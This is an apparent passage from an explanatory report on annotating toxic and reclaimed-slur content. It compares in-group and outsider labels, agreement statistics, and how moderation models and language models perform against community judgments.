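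Suvarna and colleagues then trained Llama 3.1 8B separately on labels from members, from outsiders and from both combined. This comes close to the experiment outlined in the previous section, because the posts and the model stayed the same and only the annotators changed. Accuracy against members' labels was 75.2% after training on members' labels, 74.9% with the combined labels and 72.3% with outsiders' labels. Without this training, it was 64.3%.

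Most of the improvement thus came from training on posts of this kind, regardless of who labelled them. The gap between training on members' labels and training on combined labels was two test posts, and the gap between members' and outsiders' labels was about 19. Training on members' labels also had an advantage because members supplied the test labels. The results slightly favour members' labels, but the study had no second pool of outsiders to show how much of the gap is due to chance.

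### Reclaimed slurs and disagreement within a community

Members of a group sometimes reclaim a slur that targets them, using it among themselves as a sign of pride or friendship. Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (*IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, April 2026) examined how far members agree about this reclaimed use. They selected 100 posts for each of three slurs: the anti-gay f-word, the b-word for women and the n-word. Twenty-one people from the targeted communities labelled the posts, with at least six people for each slur. For each post, they said whether a moderation system should report it as hate speech, first assuming that its author belonged to the group and then assuming that the author did not.

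The table shows Krippendorff's alpha for four of the questions.

| Question | f-word | b-word | n-word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the slur derogatory here? | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| Is it reclaimed? | 0.10 | 0.21 | −0.03 |
| Report it, if the author is a member? | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| Report it, if the author is an outsider? | 0.24 | 0.25 | −0.06 |

Only 11% to 13% of posts got the same answer from all their annotators on whether the slur was reclaimed. The low alpha therefore reflects real disagreement, though alpha can also be low merely because one answer is rare. Of the seven annotators interviewed, one trans participant considered the f-word a term for gay men to reclaim and felt like an outsider to it.

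The study's design probably lowered agreement as well. Annotators had no training, saw each post without the surrounding conversation and had to imagine its author. Some struggled to imagine any reclaimed use of the words. Because the annotators came from three networks for AI researchers, Chance and colleagues do not claim that their opinions represent whole communities.

The researchers compared the share of annotators who would report each post with Perspective's score for attacks on identity. For posts containing the n-word, the average difference was 0.14 when the poster was an outsider and 0.42 when the poster was Black. Perspective gave every post containing the word a score of at least 0.40, including one that paraphrased a song lyric. For the b-word, the difference was about 0.2 whether or not the poster was an outsider.

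Chance and Chang returned to these 300 posts in November 2026, because Perspective is being retired and language models are replacing it. They tested four moderation systems (OpenAI's Omni-Moderation, Llama Guard 3, ShieldGemma and WildGuard) and four general models (GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and WildLlama 7B). None reliably matched the community's labels, and all did worst on language that Black communities have reclaimed. The moderation systems had no clear advantage over the general models. When Chance and Chang added definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use to the prompt, the models' explanations changed more than their decisions.

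Some of the apparent failures may come from the scoring. Llama Guard and WildGuard cannot classify a slur as reclaimed, so the researchers counted any flag from these systems as a "derogatory" label. Correctly flagging a post that uses a slur affectionately but threatens someone else would then count as an error. Annotators also agreed less about reclamation for the n-word than for any other slur. Another six members of the community might label those posts differently, so a system cannot reliably match the labels. Newer models may handle the posts better, but they would still be scored against labels like these.

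### Whether one in-group label can be the standard

Suvarna and colleagues recommend group members' labels as the standard for toxicity, but warn that a single score for a group hides the range of opinions within it. Chance and colleagues argue that in-group annotation alone cannot produce reliable labels for reclaimed language. Separating the size of the panel from the amount of disagreement in the community makes the two positions easier to reconcile.

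Suppose 60% of a community's members would report a certain post. A random panel of three would vote to report it 65% of the time, and two such panels would disagree 46% of the time. A panel of 21 would vote to report it about 83% of the time. Recruiting more members therefore makes the label a better estimate of the majority view, but the label still doesn't reflect the view of the other 40%, and a system that sided with them would be marked wrong.

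Following the majority of the targeted group's members is reasonable when most of them agree and mainly outsiders disagree, as may be the case for some stereotypes in ModelCitizens. A post containing a reclaimed slur can deserve different labels depending on who wrote it, but platforms often do not know the author's identity. Chance and colleagues oppose having systems guess it, because guessing would require surveillance of the people it is meant to protect.

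Researchers can test a system against the share of members who would report a post, with separate figures for in-group and out-group authors, instead of choosing a single answer. A score of 0.6 would then be correct for the post in the example. The platform would still have to decide whether 60% is enough to justify removing it.
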